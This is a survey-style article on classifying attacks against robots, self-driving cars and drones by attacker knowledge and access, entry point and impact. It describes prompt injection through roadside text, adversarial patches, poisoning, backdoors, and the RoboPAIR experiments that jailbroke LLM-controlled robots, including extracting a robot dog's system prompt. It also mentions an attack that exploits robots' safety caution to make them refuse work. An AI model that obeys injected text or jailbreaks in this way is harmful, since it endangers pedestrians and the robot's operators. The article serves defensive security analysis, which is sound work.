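# Classifying attacks on robots, autonomous vehicles and drones by attacker capability, target component and impact

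## Embodied AI systems and why attacks on them are classified

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses the physical world, uses at least one learned model to help decide what to do, and acts on that world. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, warehouse arms and camera drones. Because these machines move, someone who corrupts their inputs, training data or software can cause a collision or an injury, whereas the same interference with a chatbot would produce only bad text. The literature is already large. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers about attacks, defences and related work on vision and language models.

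The most important features for classifying attacks on robots, autonomous vehicles and drones are what the attacker knows and can access, which component the attacker corrupts, and how the machine's behaviour changes as a result.

### The sensing-to-action cycle

A delivery robot carrying a parcel along a pavement records an image with its camera. A learned model detects a pedestrian, a kerb and a parked bicycle in the image. Other software combines these detections with the robot's position to form a world state, a structured record of where the robot is and what surrounds it. A planner uses the world state and the delivery address to produce a plan, for instance to wait for the pedestrian and then pass the bicycle on the left. A controller turns the plan into a command that sets wheel speeds and steering angles. The robot rolls forward half a metre, and the camera records the next image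 from the new position.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the same loop as a chain:

$$\text{inputs} \to \text{world state} \to \text{reasoning} \to \text{plan} \to \text{action} \to \text{robot's new state} \to \text{new surroundings}$$

The system's inputs are the user's task (such as an address), stored context such as history and retrieved documents, and the current raw observation. The resulting action changes the robot's state and physical surroundings, and the next observation records these changes. Liu and colleagues use the term "trust boundary" for any point where information passes into a stage with more power over decisions or movement. An attacker who corrupts information before it crosses such a boundary may never need to attack the motors directly.

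The loop can also amplify an error or correct it. A small steering mistake moves the camera, which changes the next image and the decision based on it, so the error can grow over many cycles. But a robot that misses the bicycle in one image may detect it in the next and adjust its course.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

The delivery robot just described is a modular system, with separate components for perception, localization (working out the robot's position), planning and control. Engineers can record what each component passes to the next. In an end-to-end system, one model maps sensor input directly to control actions. The world state, reasoning and plan in the chain above may never appear as separate quantities.

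Many recent end-to-end robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. A visual encoder converts the image into numerical features. A large language model, called the language backbone, combines those features with the instruction. An action decoder then converts the result into motor commands, either by choosing from a fixed set of movements or by producing continuous values, depending on the design. Each part has its own weaknesses. For example, an attacker can feed altered images to the encoder, and the backbone has the known faults of language models.

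In symbols, a VLA is a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$: given all observations up to time $t$ and an instruction $l$, it assigns a probability to each possible action $a_t$. The parameters $\theta$ come mostly from behaviour cloning, that is, from imitating recorded demonstrations. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the action that the demonstrator took at step $t$, training minimizes the loss

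$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_t$$

averaged over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of demonstrations with their instructions. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to what the demonstrator did. An attacker therefore has two openings: the demonstrations in $\mathcal{D}$ before the robot goes into service, and the observations and instructions afterwards. The first is a practical worry, since developers pool recordings from many places. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many of them use, holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

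Attacks on modular robots are easier to classify than attacks on end-to-end robots. If a modular robot runs into a pedestrian, an investigator may find from the logs that the pedestrian never entered the world state, which suggests that perception failed. With an end-to-end robot, the investigator has only the input image and the resulting steering command. Liu and colleagues concede that their labels involve judgement, especially for VLAs that tie perception and action closely together. Some robots fall between the two designs. In these, a language model writes the plan and a conventional controller carries it out, which leaves at least one point where software can inspect the plan before the robot moves.

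### Mechanisms of attack

A mechanism is the technique that an attacker uses. Six names recur throughout the literature.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites altered stop signs that a vision model classified as speed limit signs. An adversarial example printed on a surface is called an adversarial patch.

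Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. For example, a transmitter can imitate positioning satellites so that a robot computes the wrong location. In computer security, the term first meant one machine on a network posing as another, and some authors still use it that way.

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker might add recordings of a robot driving through red lights, so that the model learns to do the same. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a robot might drive normally for months but stop abruptly whenever it sees a certain yellow sticker. Ordinary testing is a weak guard against backdoors because attackers design them to preserve normal performance when the trigger is absent.

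Language models introduced two further mechanisms. A jailbreak is an instruction worded to make a model do what its safety training should make it refuse, such as a request for a forbidden manoeuvre presented as a scene in a story. Prompt injection is text from an unauthorized source that a model treats as an instruction, such as a notice on a wall that a robot obeys as if its operator had sent it. A jailbreak arrives through a channel from which the robot is supposed to take orders, whereas the person who posted the notice has no right to give it any. Usage varies here too, and some authors call hostile text from the user "direct prompt injection".

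These names overlap. For example, an attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor that a printed patch triggers. A paper could call this a poisoning, backdoor or patch attack.

### Security and safety

Suppose the delivery robot fails to detect a bicycle lying across the pavement and runs into it. If low sun washed out the image, this is a safety failure with no attacker. If someone put an adversarial patch on the bicycle to make the detector miss it, the robot's security has failed as well. The robot makes the same error and does the same damage in both cases, so the damage alone does not show which one happened. Liu and colleagues define security as protection against intentional adversaries, while safety also covers harm from accidental perception errors, poor plans and unstable control.

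Intention has long been part of the definition of an attack. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, defined an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes to achieve an unauthorized result, and left it to the system's owner or administrator to decide what is authorized. Under a strict reading of this definition, a researcher who fools her own robot in an experiment has not attacked it. Researchers in embodied AI still call such experiments attacks, and a classification that excluded them would lose much of its evidence. It should therefore treat each experiment as a stand-in for an attack that an outsider could carry out, and record the outsider's knowledge and access rather than the researcher's.

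Researchers in this field use "safety" and "security" loosely. The two 2026 surveys with "safety" in their titles deal largely with deliberate attacks, which are security problems under the definition above. Vassilev and colleagues limit their scope to security and exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

### What a classification is for

The first use of a classification is to compare attacks. Howard worked at Sandia National Laboratories and Longstaff at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center had handled internet security incidents since 1988. They found that organizations could not combine their records because each used its own terms. Vassilev and colleagues gave a similar reason for their work on machine learning 27 years later. The same problem can arise with robots. Two papers may each report how often a patch attack succeeds, but the figures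 are hard to compare if one attacker had the model's full parameters and the other had only a printer.

Classifying attacks also shows which components researchers have rarely studied. Liu and colleagues sorted 58 records of attacks, collected up to August 2026, into twelve points of entry. A record can count under more than one. Perception and sensors appeared in 29 records, and the interface through which a model issues actions also appeared in 29. The world state appeared in 4, and context and memory in 2. These low counts do not show that the components are secure, and Liu and colleagues warn against using the number of papers to measure danger.

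The choice of categories can change a risk rating. Rabitti, Khorrami Chokami and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy of cyber risk taxonomies*, looked at how companies and insurers sort cyber losses. They point out that the same event can fall into different classes of frequency and severity under different schemes, which changes the estimate of expected loss. They also found that schemes based on methods of attack help an organization keep attackers out, while schemes based on harm help it limit losses once an attacker has succeeded.

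The last and most practical use of classification is defence. AVOIDIT, a taxonomy by Simmons, Ellis and Shiva, pairs attacks on computer networks with ways to contain them and repair the damage. Classifying an attack on a robot correctly can help its developers decide which defences to fund. A robot needs perception that withstands altered images to resist an adversarial patch. Better perception doesn't help if the attack is a written notice that the robot reads correctly, so the robot also needs rules about whose instructions to follow.

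### Tests of a good classification

Howard and Longstaff list six properties, which they took from earlier work:

1. The categories do not overlap.
2. Together they cover every possibility.
3. Their definitions are clear enough to leave no doubt about where a case belongs.
4. Repeated classification gives the same result, whoever does it.
5. People in the field find the scheme logical enough to adopt.
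6. It yields some insight.

Rabitti and colleagues give a shorter list of criteria that keeps completeness, exclusivity and clarity, and adds that it should be possible to divide each class into subclasses as experience grows. This suits a field in which VLAs barely existed a few years ago. Both teams accept that a usable taxonomy may fail some of its criteria. Howard and Longstaff call any taxonomy an approximation of reality and expect it to fall short in some respects.

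They used these tests to reject most earlier classifications. One earlier book listed 24 terms, including "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does damage when a set condition arises). These terms overlap, since a virus may contain a logic bomb, and real attackers use several methods at once. The list of robot attack mechanisms given earlier has the same fault. Sorting attacks by result alone was little better. Nearly any attack can be classed as corrupting information, leaking it or making it unavailable, but the analyst learns very little from doing so.

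The solution was to classify attacks by several properties at once. In *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997) sorted break-ins from a realistic experiment by both technique and result, and introduced the term "dimension" in their discussion of classification. Howard's work from the same year, as described by Applegate and Stavrou, classified 4,299 internet incidents and included the attackers and their objectives as well as technical details. His later scheme with Longstaff describes an attack as a sequence in which a tool exploits a vulnerability to perform an action on a target, with an unauthorized result.

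Few people have tested such schemes independently. Daigle (2001), in *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, used a questionnaire to evaluate both versions of Howard's taxonomy and judged them satisfactory, with an apparent preference for the later one. Approval in a questionnaire is weaker evidence than two analysts separately assigning the same labels. Perhaps more importantly, Daigle also found that the organizations gathering incident reports collected only part of the information the taxonomy needed. Derbyshire, Green and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Cyber Security Attack Taxonomies*, tested seven taxonomies on historical attacks and against a set of criteria. The attacks were on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment, so this test is a closer precedent for robots than one on office networks would be.

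### Three axes for one attack

In a hypothetical case, a printed notice beside the pavement carries an order for passing delivery robots to turn into a side street. A robot's camera records the notice, its model reads it correctly, and the robot turns.

In terms of attacker capability, this person needs only black-box knowledge (what anyone can learn from a model's inputs and outputs) and access to the roadside, not a password or access to the robot's network. In terms of target component, the entry point (the first component or channel that the attacker directly corrupts) is the text in the robot's surroundings. Liu and colleagues classify such attacks under the "physical semantic environment" and record planning and action as later stages on the propagation path. The impact is that the model has followed a false instruction and the machine has left its route, which could lead to a late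 delivery or a collision, depending on the side street.

Liu and colleagues describe an attack by four items, $\langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$: the first compromised boundary, the mechanism, the propagation path and the final effect. $B_0$ matches the target axis and $E$ matches the impact axis. The attacker's access is not one of the four items, although they note it separately for each study. Vassilev and colleagues do include the attacker's capabilities and knowledge among their five dimensions, along with the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle and the attacker's goals. But goals cover only the effects the attacker wanted, and a robot can also do great harm that nobody planned.

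A few invented attacks on the same delivery robot make it plain why one axis is not enough.

| Attack | Attacker capability | Entry point | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed order to turn | Black-box knowledge; access to the roadside | Text in the surroundings | Robot drives into traffic |
| Adversarial patch on a barrier | Full knowledge of the vision model; access to the roadside | Camera image | Robot hits the barrier |
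| False satellite signals | No knowledge of any model; a transmitter within range | Positioning receiver | Robot drives into traffic |
| Poisoned demonstrations | Access to training data; no presence on the street | Training data | Robot drives into traffic |

Sorting these attacks by impact alone would put the printed order, the false signals and the poisoned demonstrations in one class, although each needs a different remedy. The printed order calls for a rule about whose text the robot may obey, the false signals for a check of the computed position against what the camera shows, and the poisoned demonstrations for an audit of the training data. Sorting by access alone would group the printed order with the patch, because both attackers stand on the same pavement. It would hide that the patch defeats the robot's vision, while the printed order works only if the robot can read it. Sorting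 by entry point alone would identify the right remedy but not how urgent it is, since the same printed order might send one robot down a quiet lane and another across a tram line.

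## What the attacker knows and can reach

An attacker's capability consists of knowledge of the model and the machine around it, and access, which is what the attacker can touch, transmit to or edit. Researchers often describe both with a single label such as "white-box", so readers cannot tell how hard the attack would be for an outsider.

### Grades of knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) describe a white-box attacker as someone who knows everything about the learning system, including its training data, architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has a level of knowledge anywhere between these two.

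The middle grade, grey-box, covers a very wide range of attackers. One knows the model's architecture but not its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights). This attacker has to train a model of the same design and hope that it makes the same mistakes. Another has the parameters but not the training data, and can run the model on their own computer and try any image on it. Readers can't tell from the word "grey-box" alone which of these attackers the researchers had in mind.

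Researchers often assume white-box knowledge even when few real attackers would have it. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less, and NIST gives this worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. White-box attackers also know the defences, so they can, for example, design an input to get past a filter. The label therefore indicates how severe a test was but is a poor guide to who could repeat the attack on a street.

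Criminals often manage with much less. In a study summarized by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using mathematical optimization. But nobody can set traps for moving cars as cheaply as a criminal can put up hundreds of phishing pages and keep the ones that work.

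### Why knowledge and access are separate

The mathematics of an adversarial example makes the difference clear. Suppose that $x$ is a camera image, $f_\theta$ is a model with parameters $\theta$, and $t$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. An early formulation, which NIST credits to Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x+\delta) = t$$

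An attacker who knows the parameters $\theta$ can calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer and adjust $\delta$ accordingly. The attacker also needs enough access to add $\delta$ to what the camera records, for example by painting the road or using software that edits the image before it reaches the model.

A thief who has copied the model's parameters $\theta$ but lives on another continent has no way to deliver $\delta$. A person beside the road with a pot of paint can deliver almost any marking without a login, but may need the model's parameters to work out which marking to paint. The two could also work together, with the thief designing the marking and the painter copying it onto the road months later without knowing anything about machine learning.

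Access can also give an attacker knowledge. Someone who can read a developer's training data but not edit it cannot poison the model, but can study the data to prepare a stronger attack of another kind. NIST makes the same point about source code and model parameters. A classification should therefore record whether an attacker can read a file or change it.

### Distance, equipment, time and queries

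Attacking a vehicle from the street has practical limits that attacking it through a login does not. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects attacks for which these limits vary widely. A false lane marking stays on the road after the attacker leaves. An attacker who shines a laser into a car's camera as the car nears a traffic light must be there at that moment and hit a moving target. Another attack uses a patch on the back of a truck, so the attacker has to drive in front of the victim. The equipment ranges from paint and stickers to projectors, 3D printers, lasers and a drone that carries a patch into another drone's view.

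The number of queries an attacker can make also limits the attack. A black-box attacker can make up for missing knowledge by trying many inputs and learning from the replies. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, so the attacker can tell whether the last change helped. The search is harder when a service returns only the final answer. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

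An attacker can send a thousand queries to a cloud service without much difficulty. On a road, each query could mean altering a sign and waiting for a suitable car, and the attacker would see only whether the car braked, not a score or label. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots run by large language models (LLMs), describes the same difficulty with commercial robots that accept only voice commands, where repeatedly refining an instruction is slow and costly. An attacker can avoid much of this by buying the same product and experimenting on it in private, which adds the product's price to the cost of the attack.

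### A taxonomy of 21 attacks on vehicles

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues built their classification from published experiments. They searched three databases and found 9,748 papers, published from January 2017 to January 2024, on attacks against autonomous vehicles. They narrowed these to 1,125 by filtering on journals and conferences, to 83 by reading titles, and to 30 by reading abstracts. Following citations to and from those 30 brought the total to 50, and they kept 21 after reading the papers in full.

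The review excluded attacks that did not target a learned model, such as those that only blinded a sensor. It also excluded papers that showed an attack fooling a model but did not show that a vehicle then misbehaved. The 21 included papers therefore describe attacks that worked on a whole vehicle, usually a simulated car, and they cannot show how often such attacks fail. The filter on journals and conferences removed communications journals, among others, before anyone read their papers. The search also ended too early to include most research on VLAs.

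The taxonomy has twelve categories, which fit the three axes fairly well. Four describe the attacker and the circumstances:

- the attacker's knowledge
- the attacker's capability
- the type of attack, which is either poisoning or evasion (altering inputs after training)
- the scenario, such as a car approaching an intersection

Another four describe the target: the kind of vehicle, the model, the driving system and the object that the attacker alters. The last four describe the results: how specific the model's error is, how specific the vehicle's failure is, what the model got wrong and what the vehicle did.

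Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues grade an attacker's knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the system. At the model level, a white-box attacker has the code that produced the model and the data that trained and tested it, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. At the system level, a white-box attacker has unrestricted knowledge of the whole vehicle, including its source code and hardware specifications, while a black-box attacker knows only the sensor inputs and the resulting movement. Only the system level has a grey-box grade, for an attacker who has the code of some components.

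An attacker's capabilities can be sorted into four types. The attacker may change the environment, for example by placing an object on the road, or interfere with a sensor, for example by pointing a laser at it. The attacker may also interfere with software, which includes intercepting data between two components, or manipulate the model, which includes planting backdoors through the training data. These types also underlie three threat models, which are sets of assumptions about an attacker's position.

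| Threat model | What the attacker changes | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | The surroundings or a sensor's input | 12 | Dots on a road that a car mistakes for a lane line |
| Inside, at inference (while the trained model is in use) | The data on its way to the model | 6 | Malware that alters the camera feed |
| Inside, at training | The data from which the model learns | 3 | Poisoned examples that plant a backdoor |

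One paper appears under both inside models. The attack that uses a patch on the back of a truck appears under none of the three models, although it looks like an outside attack.

In 15 of the 21 papers in the published tables, the attacker knows everything about the model (white-box) and almost nothing about the rest of the car (black-box). In total, 18 papers assume white-box knowledge of the model and 18 assume black-box knowledge of the system. A few papers also test a second version of the attack in which the attacker knows less.

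This combination suits a researcher's circumstances, because many vision models are public and methods for fooling them have existed for years. The researcher designs a patch against the model, places it in a simulated street and watches what the car does. The researcher doesn't need to know how the planner works if the error passes through it anyway. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should not expect secrecy about the system to protect a vehicle. They add that an attacker who wants one particular failure needs to know more about the system than one who would accept any malfunction.

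### Why a roadside attack is harder than it looks

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues rank outside attacks as the easiest to mount because they require the fewest permissions. An attacker can alter a billboard, for example, without breaking into a car's computer. But nine of the twelve papers in the outside group assume white-box knowledge of the model. If the manufacturer keeps the model secret, the attacker must obtain it before designing the billboard, perhaps by bribing an employee or extracting it from a car, and the "outside" label doesn't reflect that step. The team recognize this need for model access and consider such attacks less realistic unless the model has leaked or the attacker has a close substitute.

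If the file leaks, anyone who obtains it can rehearse the attack in private until it works, then carry it out on the street only once. Publishing the file has the same effect. Nine of the 21 papers used Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, so much of what a white-box attacker needs is already public. The term "white-box" therefore covers both files that anyone can download and files that an attacker would have to steal.

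With a substitute model, the attacker solves the equation above for other parameters $\theta'$ and hopes that the same $\delta$ also fools the real model. This often works, and researchers call it transfer. An attacker can train the substitute on the target's outputs, or combine several models without querying the target. NIST cites work by Demontis and colleagues, who found that success depends mainly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the substitute is. Unlike with a leaked model, the attacker can't tell how closely a substitute matches the target without testing on the real system. Even so, researchers evaded the commercial email filter Proofpoint by training an imitation of it and applying what they learned to the original.

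An attacker can carry out some roadside attacks without using a model. Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and road signs onto roads and other flat surfaces, and cars reacted as if the images were real. The attacker has nothing to calculate, because a picture of a pedestrian works by looking like one. Jing and colleagues placed small white marks on a road, which a Tesla's lane recognition detected as a line. Of the 21 papers, only these two tested production cars, and the taxonomy classifies both as black-box for model and system. They also show better than the white-box experiments what a stranger with a projector or paint could do.

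### Where the coders disagreed

At least two team members read and labelled each paper, and they met weekly to settle their differences. Of the 228 cells in their shared spreadsheet, readers chose different categories in about 20 (9%), which counted as major disagreements, and had minor disagreements over how to word a category in about 80 (35%). The final tables have 21 rows and 12 columns, or 252 cells, so the count of 228 seems to leave out part of the material.

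The attacker's knowledge was at first the most disputed category, even though white-box and black-box are among the most familiar terms in the field. The next most disputed were the specificity of the attack or error and the object attacked. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the disputes arose because the categories were hard to interpret consistently and some papers did not supply the information.

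Many authors never state their threat model, which was clearly part of the problem. The team often had to infer it from the description of the algorithm. Two careful readers can infer different threat models from the same algorithm, and a better definition of "white-box" wouldn't help if the authors don't mention whether the attacker had the model's weights.

But what the papers leave out can't explain all the disagreements, because these became rarer over twelve meetings while the papers stayed the same. The definitions improved over that time, and the team report that the categories and their labels became much clearer. Some of this progress may only mean that the readers had agreed on a convention for filling gaps. A stronger test would be to give the final definitions to two new readers and have them classify the papers without any meetings.

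The finished classification is still inconsistent in places. The tables describe Wang and colleagues' attack as adversarial patches for stop signs and pedestrians' shirts, but the discussion of threat models groups it with malware as an inside attack. The tables also grade the attacker's knowledge of the system as black-box, although the patch design took account of the vehicle's acceleration limits, steering rates and sensor positions. That grade is defensible because such figures may be public, but grey-box would be just as reasonable. The discussion counts four papers with black-box knowledge of the model, whereas the tables mark six, three of which also have a white-box version.

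The label causes the problem in these cases, because one word has to cover what the attack required, what the researchers happened to have and what an outsider could obtain. Recording each separately, and allowing "not stated" as an answer, would remove some of the guesswork.

### Three robots and three levels of access

Experiments on language models in robots have the same difficulty. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested jailbreaks at three levels of access, with a different machine at each level. The white-box target was Dolphins, an open-source driving model from NVIDIA that takes a short video as input and writes a driving plan. The grey-box target was a Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The black-box target was the Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree Robotics that passes spoken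 commands to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

Their method, RoboPAIR, automates the search for a jailbreak. One language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers it. Two other models score the answer, one for whether it is harmful and the other for whether the robot could execute it. The first model uses the scores to try again, for at most ten rounds. Robey and colleagues compared this with a plain request and with a fixed template written by hand. They tried each method five times on each of seven harmful tasks, such as colliding with a person.

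| Target | Level of access | Plain request | Fixed template | RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | White-box | 5 of 35 | 33 of 35 | 35 of 35 | A written plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it |
| Jackal | Grey-box | 1 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot took actions that served the harmful task |
| Go2 | Black-box | 3 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot physically carried out the request |

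RoboPAIR succeeded every time at all three levels of access, and the template did almost as well, so less access made no visible difference. The comparison can't isolate the effect of access, because the machine, the language model and the standard of success changed along with it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The results do show that these three machines were so easy to jailbreak that more knowledge could hardly have helped the attacker.

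The labels also mean something different for each machine. Dolphins counts as white-box because its weights are public, but RoboPAIR doesn't use the weights. It only exchanges text with its target, so the same attack would work through a query interface. The label describes what an attacker could have known, which is much more than this attack needed.

For the Jackal, the attacker had access to the language model, the system architecture and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before any user speaks. Robey and colleagues call this grey-box partly because the planner cannot adjust the sensors, bypass its set of permitted functions or control the robot's conventional software. These limits on the robot's language model affect how far the damage can spread, so they belong with the propagation path and have little to do with what the attacker knows.

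The Go2 was a black box to Robey and colleagues at first, but they got the robot to disclose its system prompt, which listed 24 functions for movements and other actions. They combined that prompt with OpenAI's online service to make a substitute for the robot, searched for jailbreaks on the substitute, and read the successful ones aloud to the real robot through its phone app. They couldn't be certain which version of GPT the robot used, so they repeated the search with GPT-4 and again succeeded in all 35 attempts. A classification that records only what attackers know at the start would omit the fact that these attackers knew a good deal about how the robot worked by the time the attack reached it.

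Robey and colleagues call RoboPAIR efficient because it finds a jailbreak within a few rounds, while *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes it as computationally demanding and dependent on significant access to the target. Both descriptions are reasonable for the Go2. The attackers did not have to test every draft on the robot by voice, but only because they had already extracted the system prompt and built a good substitute.

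The most useful knowledge for the attacker in these experiments was a list of the robot's functions. PAIR, an earlier method for attacking chatbots, succeeded in only 5 of 35 attempts on the Jackal, largely because its requests led to incorrect use of those functions. RoboPAIR gives the list to the model that writes the requests, and it succeeded in all 35 attempts. It also adds examples of harmful actions and a check on whether the robot could execute the answer, so the list doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, brief documentation of the functions may help this attacker more than access to the model's weights.

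None of the three labels covers how an attacker gains access to send the robot commands. Robey and colleagues used the ordinary user interface. An outsider who wanted to misuse somebody else's Go2 would first need the owner's app or some other way to issue commands, and getting that could be the hardest part of a real attack.

### Lists of capabilities and ratings of effort

NIST lists the things an attacker may control without estimating how hard it is to gain control of them. For predictive models, which classify or score their inputs, the list has six entries:

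- control of some of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs after deployment
- control of the source code
- query access
- "label limit", which marks that the attacker cannot choose the labels on poisoned examples

An attacker can have four capabilities against generative models, which produce text or other content. Control of training data, control of the model and query access were listed earlier. The fourth, "resource control", is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.

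Robots fit these lists awkwardly. Sticking a patch on a barrier to fool an object detector counts as control of the deployed model's inputs, while putting up a written order for a language model to read is closer to resource control. The same person could do both with the same materials, and the category changes only because the robot contains a different kind of model. Control of inputs also covers both the patch and malware that edits the camera feed, although the attacker has to go to the street to place the patch and break into the system to install the malware.

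Carmakers instead rate attacks by the effort they take. Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), a joint standard for the cybersecurity of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, give each route to an attack a feasibility rating. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists four levels: high if the attack takes little effort, medium or low if it takes more, and very low if it takes a great deal. According to the *Attack Feasibility* page of the software company itemis, engineers estimate effort rather than probability because attackers choose the route that takes the least effort.

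The standard allows three ways to determine the rating, which sometimes give different results. One scores five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item or component, window of opportunity and equipment. Elapsed time includes both searching for the weakness and carrying out the attack. No Magic, whose software supports this analysis, assigns a number to each factor and adds the numbers.

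An attack by Cao and colleagues illustrates the factors. They designed a traffic cone shaped like a broken one, and neither the camera nor the laser scanner of a simulated car running Baidu Apollo detected it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify this as an outside attack with white-box knowledge of the model and black-box knowledge of the system. The table rates three versions of the attack. Its entries are illustrative estimates, given in words instead of the standard's numbers.

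| Factor | Designing a cone against Apollo's public models | Designing a cone against a carmaker's secret models | Printing a finished design that someone else supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Weeks | Months, including the theft of the models | A day or two |
| Specialist expertise | Machine learning | Machine learning and computer intrusion | Ability to use a 3D printer |
| Knowledge of the item | Public | Closely guarded | None beyond the design file |
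| Window of opportunity | Wide, since a cone takes seconds to place | Wide on the road, narrow for the theft | Wide |
| Equipment | Computer and 3D printer | Computer, 3D printer and intrusion tools | 3D printer |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | High |

All three versions put the same kind of object on the same kind of road and depend on someone having had full knowledge of the model. The taxonomy would therefore give them identical labels for threat model and capability. Their ratings range from very low to high because engineers consider the effort needed to obtain that knowledge, and a person who prints a finished design spends almost no effort obtaining it.

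The five factors also have gaps when the target is a learned model. They don't include the number of queries, so an engineer would have to account for it under elapsed time or the window of opportunity. They also have only one entry for knowledge, which doesn't separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the vehicle. Feasibility is separate from the standard's impact rating, which covers the harm to people and property. An engineer could first record the NIST capability and the two grades of knowledge, then rate the effort needed to obtain them by the easiest route. If a carmaker's models leaked, the capability and knowledge entries would stay the same, but the feasibility rating for its cars would rise from very low to about medium.

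## Which component counts as the target

If an attacker puts up a roadside sign that makes a self-driving car brake hard, an investigator could record any of five things as the target: the sign, the camera that photographed it, the model that misinterpreted what the image meant for the car, the planner that issued the command to stop, or the brakes that carried it out. Published classifications don't settle which one to record, because they use "target" loosely. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, for example, record both the model under attack and the object that the attacker altered.

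The choice of target affects which parts engineers inspect to prevent the next incident. If they treat the brakes as the target, they will inspect a part that worked, and the camera may have worked too. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), researchers took over the decisions of embodied AI systems with misleading text in the surroundings, without hacking any software. If the sign carried this kind of text, the camera recorded it correctly and the error was in the car's decision to follow it.

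### Entry point, mechanism, path and effect

The word "target" is ambiguous because it can refer to where the attacker got in, what the attacker passed through or what finally went wrong. Liu and colleagues separate these with a four-part description $\langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$ (entry point, mechanism, propagation path and effect). They define the entry point as the earliest boundary at which an attacker can act directly on information the system uses and make it untrustworthy. The path $P = (B_1, \ldots, B_k)$ lists, in order, the later boundaries that the corruption crosses.

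A component can be on the path without having failed. Liu and colleagues include perception in the path for hostile text, even though they define this kind of attack as one in which the sensor reads the text correctly. The path is therefore useful to an engineer as a list of places where a check could have stopped the attack, not as a list of parts to repair. In the car's case, the planner could have compared the order on the sign with the map before acting on it.

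An attack's mechanism and its entry point vary independently. Prompt injection can reach a robot from a sign, a retrieved document or another robot, and sensors are open to both adversarial patches and spoofing. Liu and colleagues therefore avoid terms such as "jailbreak surface", which combine a technique with a place. They classify a backdoor by where the attacker planted it, usually the training data, and record the trigger separately.

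An attack's effect is an equally poor guide to its entry point. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, exploited robots' caution about safety to make them stop or refuse to work, without tampering with a brake or a motor. Liu and colleagues count execution as the entry point only when an attacker directly manipulates trajectories, motor commands, the stopping mechanism or the robot's availability. Without this rule, almost every successful attack on a robot would count as an attack on its motors.

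### Twelve entry points and the questions that select them

Liu and colleagues divide the system into five layers with twelve entry points and give a yes-or-no question for each. An analyst asks the questions in order and uses the first one that identifies a direct point of attack. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A tool call is a structured request from a model for other software to run a function. Middleware is the software that carries messages between a robot's programs.

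| Order | Did the attacker directly... | Entry point | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corrupt training, fine-tuning or the distribution of a model or component? | Model, data and supply chain | Development and supply chain |
| 2 | use the channel authorized to set the current task? | User instructions | External information |
| 3 | use example prompts, memory, history, retrieved documents or results from tools? | Context and memory | External information |
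| 4 | place content in the scene that the sensor reads correctly? | Physical semantic environment | External information |
| 5 | alter an image, sound, laser scan or other raw signal? | Perception and sensors | External information |
| 6 | alter the world state, position, joint readings or feedback? | World state | External information |
| 7 | target written reasoning, attention or other internal representations? | Reasoning | Cognition and decision |
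| 8 | change the goal, plan or route? | Planning | Cognition and decision |
| 9 | change code, a tool call, a skill or an action output? | Action interface | Cognition and decision |
| 10 | exploit middleware, a network, a cloud service or credentials? | Middleware and network | Infrastructure and collaboration |
| 11 | spread false information from another robot or shared records? | Robot-to-robot communication | Infrastructure and collaboration |
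| 12 | act on trajectories, motors, stopping or availability? | Execution control | Physical execution and availability |

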